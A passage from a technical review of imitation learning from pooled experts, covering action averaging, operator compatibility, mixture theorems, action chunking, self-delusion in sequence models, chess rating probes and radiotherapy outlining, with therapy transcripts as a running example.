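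They also tried repeated queries on a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck with a suction gripper. They recorded ten actions at a random tenth of moments instead of one action at every moment, which kept the dataset the same size. In one test situation, ten samples from the resulting policy covered three of the four possible grasps, while ten from an ordinary policy were all the same grasp. The extra variety substantially improved a search procedure that generated several plans and carried out the best. It also made the policy more successful without search.

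Collecting the data this way took about 30 times as much computing. It also requires a demonstrator who can respond again from exactly the same state, such as a planning program or a person working in a simulator that resets. Therapy transcripts have the same gap, but this method can't fill it because no patient can go back to the same moment to hear what a second therapist would have said.

### Tasks with two deliberate methods

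Benchmarks that contain few conflicts cannot show that conflict is harmless. When researchers build tasks around a real conflict, regression does much worse.

In the tissue-grasping task, Datres and colleagues found that a regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. One of their latent-variable policies collapsed to a single grasp during training but still succeeded 85% of the time. Learning one of the experts' methods was therefore enough, and averaging them caused most of the damage. Regression also scored zero on all four of their navigation tasks. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the generative policies found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of runs.

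Jia and colleagues deliberately split their demonstrations evenly between two options. For one task, they collected 100 demonstrations of picking up a mug by the rim and 100 by the handle. For another, they collected 100 of picking up a carrot and 100 of picking up a daikon, with a mango between the two, roughly where an average would send the gripper. On the real robots, a deterministic policy kept to one of the two options. In simulation, it sometimes learned faster than any other policy and sometimes failed completely on the same task. In a navigation test, it often got stuck near an obstacle, as an averaging policy would.

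Their flow policies also drifted towards one mode when there were few demonstrations or training ran too long, which fits the memorisation account. The MARS policy, which adds noise only where the demonstrations diverge, kept both modes, and its average success rate across four real tasks was 16.67% higher than that of the flow policies. The margin is uncertain because the mug and vegetable tests had only ten trials per policy.

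### Adding another operator's demonstrations

Datasets grow as more people contribute, and each person has their own habits, so most datasets don't contain an even mix of two methods. In *TRIP-Bag* (2026), participants used two robot arms to do the same task in the same place, and each brought the arms together in a different zone.

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, studied what happens when a new demonstrator's habits differ from those already in the data. They trained a policy on one proficient operator's demonstrations, added another person's, and trained again. In three simulated tasks, the robot had to put a square nut on a peg, put a round nut on a peg, or place a hammer in a drawer. In the round-nut task, one operator reached across the table and then down, and another did the reverse.

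| Training data | Square nut | Round nut | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base operator only | 38.7% | 13.3% | 24.7% |
| Base plus Operator 1 | 54.3% | 26.7% | 38.0% |
| Base plus Operator 4 | 27.3% | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| Base plus Operator 4, filtered | 37.3% | 13.3% | 4.0% |

Operator 1 recorded the base set for both nut tasks, so the second row shows the benefit of more data from the same source. Operator 4's data made every policy worse. In the hammer task, adding five of this operator's demonstrations to the original 25 cut the success rate by more than 20 points.

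The filter in the last row scores how compatible each new action is with the base policy. It uses five networks trained on the base data, whose combined prediction in situation s is π(s). If their predictions vary widely, the situation is novel. The compatibility of a new action a is

M = 1 − min((π(s) − a)² / λ, 1) if novelty is below η, and M = 1 otherwise

where λ and η are thresholds. An unexpected action therefore counts against an operator only in situations where the networks already agree on what to do. Removing incompatible actions restored the nut policies to roughly their original success rates but did nothing for Operator 4's hammer data.

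Gandhi and colleagues also used the score to guide people while they recorded. Four people taught a real robot arm to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The base policy, trained on 15 demonstrations by someone who always tipped the pan forward, succeeded 60% of the time. Adding five demonstrations from an unguided participant reduced the success rate to 30% on average. When the same people recorded five more with guidance, the policies reached 85%. One unguided participant tilted the pan sideways, and the resulting policy moved both sideways and forward before failing.

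Averaging is an obvious possible cause, because these policies were trained on squared error. But Gandhi and colleagues also tried a mixture density network with one component for each operator, and it didn't solve the problem. Adding operator 4's data still reduced its success rate, from 8.0% to 4.7% with the round nut and from 11.3% to 6.7% with the hammer, though scores varied by a few points between training runs. The researchers attribute this to the retrained policy following the base operator for most of a run, then switching to the new operator in a few situations where it has overfitted the new data. Such a policy could fail without averaging two actions.

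### Differences in method, skill and pace

A newcomer may differ from the base operator in skill as well as method. The square-nut demonstrations came from a public collection that graded its contributors, rating Operators 1 and 2 "better" and Operators 3 and 4 "okay". The success rates of the four policies, at 54.3%, 40.3%, 37.3% and 27.3%, follow the same order, so lower skill could explain some of the harm that Gandhi and colleagues attribute to incompatibility. The 14-point gap between the two "better" operators is stronger evidence that method matters, although the grades are coarse.

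The egg study has a similar weakness. Every participant first recorded demonstrations without guidance, so practice may have contributed to the later improvement. Lack of practice does not so easily explain the policy that moved sideways and forward at once.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, held skill constant by generating simulated demonstrations with a motion planner. On its way to an object, the robot arm had to pass through a point on a circle above it. A larger circle made the paths more curved, and the planner could either pick a random direction each time or always approach from the same one. Luo and colleagues aligned and rescaled the paths so that only their shapes differed, then measured the diversity of those shapes as

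H = ln d + ln Σλⱼ

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th independent direction of variation in shape, and d is the effective number of such directions. With no circle, H was 2.90. The largest circle raised it to 3.67 when directions were random but only to 3.00 when the direction was fixed.

As H increased, success first rose and then fell, both in simulation and on real robots. Luo and colleagues suggest that some variety helps because the policy learns what to do from more positions. When there is too much variety, the situation no longer indicates which path to follow. The best level of diversity was lower when the policy had more data or an easier task, and for a large pretrained model any increase made performance worse. Differences in human skill cannot explain the decline in simulation, because a planner produced those paths.

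Demonstrators' skill can also affect a robot's performance, even without disagreement. *Hand2Robot* (2026) trained a separate policy on each person's demonstrations, so no policy combined demonstrations from different people. When participants demonstrated the task with unfamiliar controllers, success rates still varied widely between policies, averaging 45.6% for one device and 12.2% for the other. When participants used their own hands and software converted their movements for the robot, the policies performed similarly, averaging 86.7%.

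Researchers sometimes use consistency as a measure of skill. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), 18 novices and four experts steered a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. With the same view of the hand, experts succeeded in 90% of attempts and novices in 53%. The experts' successful attempts also varied less in jerkiness.

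Some novices saw the hand as a set of points, with only the thumb and index finger highlighted. They succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for novices who saw the normal hand, and were the most consistent novices on four of five measures. Yet their data were not always the best for training. Three policies were each trained on 100 demonstrations from a different novice group. When the policies observed the whole scene in three dimensions, the one trained on this group's data did worst, succeeding within 400 steps in 46.3% of runs. When the policies instead observed the points on the hand and two on the mug, this group's data produced the best policy, with a success rate of 57.3%, but its lead was only one percentage point.

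A demonstrator can be consistent in a way that the policy cannot use, because the policy doesn't observe what the person was reacting to. Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how consistent each person was with their own earlier attempts, so two operators could both score perfectly and still use opposite methods.

People also work at different speeds. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, treat differences in path as useful strategies and differences in speed as noise. Removing the speed differences improved performance by 15%, equivalent to using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. But speed can be a strategy too. In one of Jia and colleagues' simulated tasks, an agent can cross an intersection safely by slowing down or by accelerating, so evening out its speed could remove the choice that keeps it safe.

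Some evidence favours pooling. *EgoVerse* (2026) compared training sets that each had four hours of recordings but varied from four to eight demonstrators and four to eight scenes. More variety led to better predictions for demonstrators and scenes the model had not seen. However, the study measured mean squared error, which rewards averaging, so lower error on new demonstrators doesn't show that a robot would succeed more often.

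### Choosing demonstrations by their effect on the policy

Developers increasingly handle mixed data by selecting demonstrations from it. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that score a demonstration on its own properties, such as smooth motion, from methods that estimate how useful it is for a particular policy or target task.

*CUPID* (2025) reports that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random. It instead uses influence functions, which estimate how removing a demonstration would change the trained policy, to rank demonstrations by their estimated effect on the robot's success. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence functions and beat selection methods based on states and actions by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots. Many of the demonstrations it removed were failures, so its gains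 are better evidence about the effect of skill than about the effect of disagreement.

A skilful demonstration can also be a bad example for a robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a person picking up a spoon by the edge of its head, a grip that is likely to slip when a robot tries it. Its method lets a policy attempt the task and uses the results to decide which demonstrations to keep. It can discard demonstrations of this grip even if no other demonstrator picks up the spoon differently.

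The compatibility filter uses no such results and treats the first operator's method as correct. Gandhi and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a robot learning to make breakfast. If the first person pours the cereal before the milk, the system will steer everyone after them to do the same. This hardly matters for tasks with nuts and pegs, but a filter for therapy transcripts that started from cognitive-behavioural sessions could reject psychodynamic ones as incompatible without checking how the patients fared.

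## If every step copies some expert, does the whole course hang together?

A policy can copy a real expert at every step and still fail, because the steps of one expert's method may not work when mixed with steps from another's. The risk depends largely on how much the policy can observe of its earlier actions.

Take two experts who each complete a task in two steps. One does A1 and then A2, and the other does B1 and then B2. Both methods always work, but A1 followed by B2 fails, as does B1 followed by A2. Suppose a developer trains a clone on equal numbers of demonstrations from each expert, and at the second step the clone can't tell which first step it took. Half the recorded second steps are A2 and half are B2, so a clone that has learned the data perfectly picks either one with equal probability. Its second step matches its first half the time, so it succeeds only half the time. If the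 same clone could observe its first step, it would always succeed, because in the data A2 always follows A1 and B2 always follows B1.

The blind clone does worse on longer tasks. With k equally common methods of n steps, each of the n − 1 later steps matches the first with probability 1/k, so the clone succeeds with probability k^(1−n). For five-step tasks, that is 1/16 with two methods and 1/81 with three. More demonstrations don't help, because the clone already has the right frequencies. A lopsided dataset helps a little. If 70% of the demonstrations follow method A, the clone completes five matching steps 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 17% of the time. Majority choice would always succeed here, because method A is more common at every step.

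### Switching that costs nothing on average

In other tasks, a clone can switch between experts midway and still do as well as the experts do on average. This result concerns Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, the policy takes an action a in a situation s and receives a reward R(s, a). The next situation is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), so earlier events affect the future only through the current situation. The return is the total reward over the course, usually with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1.

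The proof counts visits. A policy's occupancy measure is the expected number of times it takes action a in situation s, with the same discount:

x(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)]

The expected return V is the sum of R(s, a) · x(s, a) over all situations and actions.

Let λⱼ be the share of courses that expert j contributes, xⱼ that expert's occupancy measure and Vⱼ their expected return. A whole-course mixture that picks expert j with probability λⱼ earns Σⱼ λⱼVⱼ on average. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that a single policy earns exactly the same:

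π̂(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ(s, a) / Σₐ′ Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ(s, a′)

In state s, a perfect clone learns to take action a with probability equal to the proportion of the experts' pooled visits to s in which they took a. It makes a new choice at every step and keeps no record of which expert it was following.

The proof has two steps. First, any occupancy measure has to balance. Visits to a situation equal the courses that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere:

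Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s. These equations are linear, so if each expert's measure satisfies them, the weighted average x̂ = Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ does too. Second, any non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes each action in proportion to x. The solution's visit counts and that policy's true visit counts satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution when γ is below 1. So x̂ is the occupancy measure of π̂, and its return is

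Σ R(s, a) · x̂(s, a) = Σⱼ λⱼ Σ R(s, a) · xⱼ(s, a) = Σⱼ λⱼVⱼ

Ordinary cloning counts early and late steps equally, which corresponds to γ = 1. The argument still works if every course eventually ends.

Syed and colleagues build on a linear-programming method from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) attributes the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures to Theorem 6.9.1 in the textbook's 2005 edition. The experts may use memory, since any history-dependent policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure, according to RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*.

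The matching policy mixes the experts at each step, with weights that depend on the situation. An expert's weight in situation s is their share of the pooled visits to s, so in a situation that only exposure therapists reach, the clone copies only them. A mixture with the same weights in every situation does not guarantee this. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) notes that averaging policies directly does not, in general, average their returns.

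### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose one driver takes 10 minutes to reach a bridge and then 20 minutes to get from there to the station. A second driver takes 20 minutes and then 10, so both trips last 30 minutes. A clone that observes only that it has reached the bridge copies either driver's second half with equal probability, so its trips last 20, 30, 30 or 40 minutes. The average is still 30, as the theorem requires, although half the trips combine one driver's first half with the other's second.

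If a train leaves after 35 minutes, however, both experts always catch it, but the clone misses it one time in four. The value of a fast second half depends on how long the first half took, so catching the train is not a sum of separate rewards for the two halves. The clone would always be on time if it could also observe a clock, because on reaching the bridge after 20 minutes it would copy the driver who also took 20 minutes to get there.

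The clock helps the driver in the same way that seeing the first step helps the clone in the two-method example. That example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the blind clone cannot see the first step, which determines whether its next action will work.

### Which conditions therapy breaks

The theorem requires that rewards add up over steps, that the situation include everything relevant, that the clone fit the pooled data exactly, and that it start from the same mix of cases as the experts.

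Researchers often measure recovery in therapy only once, at the end. A single final score is still a sum of rewards, with every earlier reward equal to zero, so it can meet the first condition if it depends only on the last situation and action as the policy observes them. If the score also depends on whether the patient spent the previous month facing the feared sensations or suppressing them, the policy's input must include that history.

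The second condition is therefore the more important one. A reinforcement-learning textbook chapter hosted by Drake University treats it as a restriction on the state, which must include every aspect of past interaction that affects the future. Suppose two patients each write that their heart is racing again, one after four sessions of learning that the sensation is harmless and the other after four sessions of learning to slow their breathing. A clone that sees only the latest message is like the blind clone at its second step. Conversational models normally read the earlier conversation too, so they are more like the clone that can see its first step.

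Even a full transcript omits things. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that human demonstrators inevitably draw on earlier observations, private preferences and other information that the recording leaves out. The effect on the theorem depends on what kind of information is missing. A therapist's unspoken plan causes no difficulty by itself, because the patient can respond only to what the therapist says and does. Omitting a patient's frightened expression can cause difficulty, because the expression reveals something about the patient that may affect how the next exercise goes.

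The condition of exact fit also fails in therapy. Two conversations rarely reach the same point in the same words, so a policy has to generalise from similar ones and will make errors. Those errors can lead to situations that no expert recorded, where the policy makes more. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an average error of ε per step reduces the cloned policy's performance by an amount of order 2^H · ε over H steps. At 20 steps, the multiplier is about a million. This is a worst case for a smooth physical system. Nobody has shown that errors in therapy grow at this rate, and they may not, because a patient who gets confusing advice can ask about it.

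The last condition fails if the clone treats people unlike those in the transcripts. A clone trained on patients with mild panic comes with no guarantee for patients with severe panic.

None of this shows that switching harms patients. If the second half of one treatment works equally well after the first half of another, the blind clone's lack of memory does little harm. Trials that deliberately combine therapies are more direct evidence on this than the theorem. If the conditions did hold, a clone of several schools with similar average outcomes would match that average, even if its individual courses failed the plan test.

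### Committing to a short sequence

A common partial remedy in robotics is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several future actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before taking another. *ACT*, a 2023 robot policy, helped popularise it, and *ODE Policy* (2026) describes it as standard in large robot models. The robot may act for half a second to a second between observations.

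Because each recorded chunk comes from one expert, a policy that learns the chunks accurately keeps to one method within each chunk. In the abstract example, a blind clone facing two methods of ten steps succeeds once in 512 attempts. With chunks of five steps, it makes two independent choices instead of ten, so it succeeds half the time. Mazza, Datres and colleagues make the same point about training data in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, noting that chunks preserve links between successive actions that are lost when the data is split into separate situation-action pairs.

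Chunking improves robot performance, but on standard benchmarks commitment to a single chunk doesn't seem to be the reason. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with a policy that kept the timing of chunking but removed the commitment. At each of ten steps, it drew a new chunk from the same earlier observation and used only the action due at that step. If committing to one chunk mattered, this policy should have done worse.

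| Task | One action per observation | Ten-step chunks | Same timing, fresh draw each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| Moving a can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| Square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Tool-Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 75.2% |

The policies in these tests showed little sign of having several modes, so successive samples rarely conflicted. We can't tell from this result whether commitment would help when there are two rival methods.

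Part of the improvement arises because people use memory even when they all follow the same method. In a LIBERO task, the demonstrator reaches a drawer handle, pauses for several steps and then pulls. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a memoryless policy has no information about how long it has waited. Suppose the pause lasts ten steps. The data contain ten waits for every pull, so a perfect clone waits with probability 10/11 at each step. It waits ten steps on average, as the theorem requires, but 38% of the time it starts pulling within the first five. If the pause secures the grip, these early pulls may fail. A chunk long enough to cover the pause can reproduce it exactly.

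Lazzati and colleagues identify two further benefits. Predictions from an older observation depend less on the policy's own recent errors, and combining predictions from observations of different ages works like averaging several models.

Zeng and colleagues emphasize memory more. They trained policies on demonstrations from programmed experts, some of which used their past and some only the present. These policies observed only the last two frames. When the experts used only the present, observing again after nearly every action worked best. When the experts used their past, acting longer between observations helped. But once a policy could observe enough of the past, observing most often worked best. In this account, chunking, or taking several actions between observations, mainly compensates for a short memory.

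Lazzati and colleagues are less optimistic about giving policies a longer history. They find that such policies usually perform very poorly in practice, and they attribute this to the many possible histories, which require far more data. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues used at least 200 demonstrations and a network designed for long histories, while the LIBERO tasks have 50 demonstrations each.

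Chunking also moves the problem to the boundary between chunks. *SEAM* (2026) describes a policy that draws new random noise for each chunk, so one chunk may begin a grasp from above and the next may attempt it from the side. Pooling demonstrations from several operators makes such conflicts more likely. The operators' different styles give the same situation several valid continuations, as *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) notes. One remedy is to average overlapping chunks. This smooths the motion, but Zeng and colleagues warn that it can bring back action averaging when the chunks follow different methods. Another remedy is to make each new chunk continue from actions the robot has already committed to.

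### Evidence of switching in mid-task

Self-driving research measures a related instability with Trajectory Prediction Consistency, which compares a planner's predicted paths over time. A lower error means steadier plans. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports errors of 1.04, 1.31 and 1.60 metres at horizons of 4, 5 and 6 seconds, which are 0.15, 0.14 and 0.01 metres lower than those of an earlier planner, MomAD. *MomADv2* (2026) cuts MomAD's average error by 6.6% by using memory selectively. These results show that plans drift, but a plan can drift without switching from one expert's method to another's.

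The driving tests in *Diffusion-2BC* have a similar limitation. When cars had to choose their own way through a simulated town, a plain diffusion policy travelled 51.9 distance units on average at its best checkpoint, while a squared-error policy travelled 124.9. The squared-error policy took exactly the same path every time, while the diffusion policy's runs varied widely without reliably corresponding to different turns. Adding a squared-error loss during training raised the diffusion policy's average to 304.7, even though it still sampled its actions at random, so poor visual features could explain much of the original failure. In a second town, the plain diffusion policy travelled 165.7 units and the squared-error policy 70.6.

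Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, directly counted how often a policy switched between two routes around an obstacle in a simulated task. One policy was meant to choose a route only when it detected that the choice was open, but when starting positions varied, it often got this wrong and never committed. When it replanned at every step, it switched routes an average of 1.38 times per attempt. Correcting the test for open choices reduced this to 0.35. In runs that replanned every ten steps, the correction raised the success rate from 74.4% to 91.2%.

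Yang's method turns a stepwise mixture into something close to a whole-course mixture. It groups the demonstrated paths into clusters without labels and learns where they diverge. At the first point of divergence, it samples one cluster, then gives that choice to the network at every later step. On a simulated kitchen task with four subtasks, it completed all four in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 29.3% for a Behavior Transformer, which chooses a cluster again each time it plans.

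An earlier version of the same system is a closer comparison because it used the same trained networks. It also drew a cluster at the start, but it drew again whenever the arm seemed to have stalled, about four times per attempt. It completed all four subtasks in only 23.0% of attempts. Yang attributed the difference to these extra draws after seeing the results, so the explanation needs a new test. A variant that drew again only after finishing a subtask reached 42.7%, close to the score for full commitment. Switching between subtasks therefore seems to have lowered the completion rate much less than switching during them.

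All of these tests took place in simulation, and commitment did not always help. In an alignment task, a change to training made the policy commit in 59% of attempts, up from 3%, with no detectable effect on success. In another obstacle task, a squared-error policy went from never succeeding to always succeeding when it planned every two steps instead of every ten. A likely reason is that once the robot drifts slightly to one side, its position reflects its earlier choice of route, and frequent planning lets the policy use that position to decide which route to copy next.

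Commitment can also prevent a necessary change. When Yang blocked the chosen route with a wall that wasn't in the demonstrations, every policy that sampled its actions, including the committed one, succeeded in only 33% to 48% of attempts. To recover, a policy had to make a new choice in response to the wall. A therapist does this when they change method because a patient isn't improving, but a stepwise mixture may switch at random while the current method is working.

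## Does a large sequence model learn one blended expert or many separate ones?

A sequence model that takes all the earlier moves in a demonstration as input can learn to distinguish the experts it was trained on, even if nobody has labelled them. The early moves are evidence about which expert is acting, and the model can predict the next move more accurately by using that evidence. Language models can do this because their input is the text so far.

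As before, λⱼ is expert j's share of the courses. Let hₜ be everything that happened before step t. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model's next action follows

π(aₜ | hₜ) = Σⱼ P(j | hₜ) · πⱼ(aₜ | hₜ)

This is a mixture of the experts' policies whose weights change as the course goes on. Each weight is a posterior probability, meaning the probability that expert j produced the history. By Bayes' rule,

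P(j | hₜ) ∝ λⱼ · πⱼ(a₁ | h₁) · πⱼ(a₂ | h₂) · … · πⱼ(aₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁)

If the patient's replies depend only on the conversation, they are equally likely whoever the therapist is, so they drop out of this product.

Suppose half the transcripts come from a school that sets homework with probability 0.8 whenever the question arises, and half from a school that sets it with probability 0.2. Each homework assignment in a transcript multiplies the odds that it came from the first school by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three assignments in a row raise that probability from 50% to 80%, then 94%, then 98%. The model now sets homework again with probability 0.79, almost the first school's rate. A mixture that weighted the two schools equally at every step would still set it with probability 0.5.

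When the model generates the course itself, its early actions determine which school it follows. It sets homework at the first opportunity with probability 0.5, and if it does, it sets homework again at the next with probability 0.68. The probability of two assignments in a row is therefore 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. Picking a school at random at the start and following it throughout gives the same probability, ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.34. The two are equal for courses of any length because the model's probabilities for successive actions multiply to Σⱼ λⱼ · πⱼ(a₁ | h₁) · … · πⱼ(aₜ | hₜ).

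Ideal sampling therefore yields a whole-course mixture, although the model never selects an expert at the start. Instead, the probability gradually concentrates on one school. After ten homework decisions, one school has a probability above 99% in about 88% of courses.

If most therapists in the data open the same way, a model sampled at low temperature will open that way with nearly every patient. That opening then makes the model more likely to imitate those therapists for the rest of the treatment. At any temperature, the model would also copy any mixing of methods within a single therapist's transcripts.

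### When the model's own actions mislead it

The formula treats every action in the history as if an expert had taken it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why this can go wrong once the model itself acts. In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, but the recordings leave out how the expert knew. In the data, opening a box is always followed by a prize. A model that has learned this perfectly opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

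Let θ be the fact that the expert knew and the model can't observe, and let oᵢ be what the model observes after action aᵢ. If an expert took the actions, the right posterior is

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) · Πᵢ P(aᵢ | θ) · P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ)

If the model took them without knowing θ, the factors P(aᵢ | θ) should go, because its choices contain no information about θ:

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) · Πᵢ P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ)

A cloned model uses the first expression in both cases.

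This does no harm when experts differ only in style. If therapists choose between exposure and slow breathing purely by habit, treating its own actions as evidence keeps the model to one method.

It does matter when therapists chose their actions because of something about the patient, such as visibly irregular breathing. Suppose half the patients in an archive breathe irregularly, and therapists teach slow breathing to 90% of them and 10% of the others. The transcripts don't record how anyone was breathing. A model trained on them randomly chooses to teach slow breathing to a new patient. It then acts as though there were a 90% chance that the patient breathes irregularly, when the chance is still 50%. If the patient gives a reply that is three times as likely from someone who breathes normally, the model's estimate falls only to 75%, when the correct figure is 25%.

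Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. When a model copying this expert counts its own choices as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any particular rival, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay divides those odds by only 3, so they double even when the machine loses. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model settled on a wrong machine. When the calculation left out the model's own choices, all three runs ended mostly on the best one.

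Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar problem for 2,000 steps and varied how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. Under some settings, the cloned policy repeated its first choice indefinitely, so it was right only one time in five, as expected from guessing. Under others, it did as well as the expert, and a small change in either error rate could switch it between these outcomes. The policy was less prone to failure when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's actions were then weaker evidence about the right answer.

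This repetition is called latching. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a familiar driving example in which an imitator that can see the brake indicator learns to brake whenever the indicator is already on. Swamy and colleagues used cloning to train policies to make simulated animals run at a target speed that only the expert could see. Policies that read the last five steps did worse on average than policies that read only the current one. Besides sparse data, latching may therefore be another reason for the poor results that Lazzati and colleagues report for policies with long histories.

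The remedy is to let the model act and have an expert supply the action they would have taken at each point it reaches. Swamy and colleagues prove that this training can match the expert's average performance over a long course if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. Recordings alone can't provide these corrections, because the rest of a recording no longer applies once the model departs from it, and another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a different kind of patient. Ortega and colleagues point out that this difficulty remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) approaches the problem with an explicit diagram of which variables cause which, including those the imitator cannot see.

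How much this matters in conversation depends on how quickly the other person's replies reveal the missing information. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when observations are informative enough. A model could ask a patient about their breathing, and the patient can type that it is normal. But a therapist who can see the patient has little reason to ask, so the transcripts would contain few examples of that question.

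### What chess models infer about their players

Chess players have numerical ratings, so chess allows a direct test of whether a model trained on pooled experts represents the differences between them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million online games. Karvonen then trained a probe, a linear classifier on the network's internal activations, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network of the same size.

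A probe can find information the network never uses, so Karvonen also changed the activations. Against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, the model scored 69.6% from the normal starting position but only 16.7% from positions reached by 20 random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of games that began with random moves as low-skill. When Karvonen added the average difference between activations in strong and weak players' games, the score from the random positions rose to 43.2%. The same kind of adjustment added less than three points from the normal start.

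The model probably inferred from the random moves that the players were weak and continued as weak players would, which is what the posterior formula implies. This is a practical drawback, because a model trained on therapy transcripts might likewise follow a clumsy opening with a poor therapist's responses, even if it could produce better ones. But the adjustment recovered only about half of the lost score, and some of the random positions may simply have been bad.

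A model may also receive the player's rating as an input, so it doesn't have to infer it. Maia-2 does this, and predicts human moves, including mistakes, at 11 rating levels. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside Maia-2 when the rating changes. They selected over a million positions where it predicted a blunder at the lowest level but the best move at higher levels.

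Jiao and colleagues tested whether the model represents less about the position when it imitates a weak player, using probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across rating levels was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes fitted at one level also worked at the others.

They then froze the rest of the network and retrained only the output layer, which turns internal activations into moves. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts, using the best move as the target at every rating. In the lowest band, below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating, it still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. The model's activations therefore contained the information needed for the better move even while it was imitating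 a novice. The starting figure is low partly because they chose positions that the model got wrong at the lowest level.

Maia-2 thus learned many ways of playing that draw on one largely shared body of knowledge about the board, so it is neither a single blended player nor a set of separate ones. This finding may not carry over fully to schools of therapy, because a cognitive-behavioural therapist and a psychoanalyst may disagree about what a patient's remark means, whereas a chess novice and a master agree on what counts as a threat to the queen.

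### Training on one practitioner or on many

If experts share most of their knowledge, a model trained on one person's work misses what it could have learned from the rest. In *PSA-Net*, Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues (2021) compared the options in radiotherapy. After surgeons remove a cancerous prostate, physicians outline on a scan the region to irradiate. The tumour is no longer visible, so the outline depends partly on judgement. The data came from 373 patients of four physicians, who all worked from the same guideline, yet a classifier identified the physician from the scan and outline 87% of the time.

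Balagopal and colleagues trained one model on all the physicians' outlines, a separate model on each physician's outlines, and another that was trained first on everyone's outlines and then adapted to each physician. A fourth design had a shared component that analysed the scan and a separate output component for each physician. They scored the overlap between the model's region A and the physician's region B as 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), so 100% means identical outlines.

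| Physician | Everyone's data | Own data only | Everyone's, then adapted | Shared analysis, separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% | 80.8% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 83.6% | 82.7% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 75.6% | 83.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 80.3% | 85.5% | 87.7% |

The models trained on one physician did worst on average, even at imitating that physician. The shared design did best for all four, although its lead over the pooled model for Physician 3 was negligible. Adapting the pooled model helped with two physicians and hurt with the other two. Results from a second hospital also supported keeping what the pooled model had learned. The original model scored 70.1% there, a new model trained on 53 of the hospital's own cases scored 83.3%, and a version of the shared design with new output components scored 87.7%.

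These scores measure agreement with a physician, not benefit to the patient. Balagopal and colleagues separately compared outcomes in 199 patients, with a median follow-up of 4.3 years, and found no significant difference between the four physicians in cancer recurrence or severe side effects. This is weak evidence that style makes no difference, because there were 37 recurrences and only nine events of severe bowel or urinary toxicity. The physicians' patients also differed in radiation dose and in whether they received hormone treatment. The study does show that a model can learn a physician's recognisable style even when nobody knows whether that style is worth copying.

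Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) made a larger but less direct comparison, using writing, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had language models and graduate-trained writers imitate award-winning authors in short passages. In one condition, general-purpose models received a description of the author's style and 20 sample excerpts. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers with graduate training in writing then chose between human and machine passages without knowing which was which.

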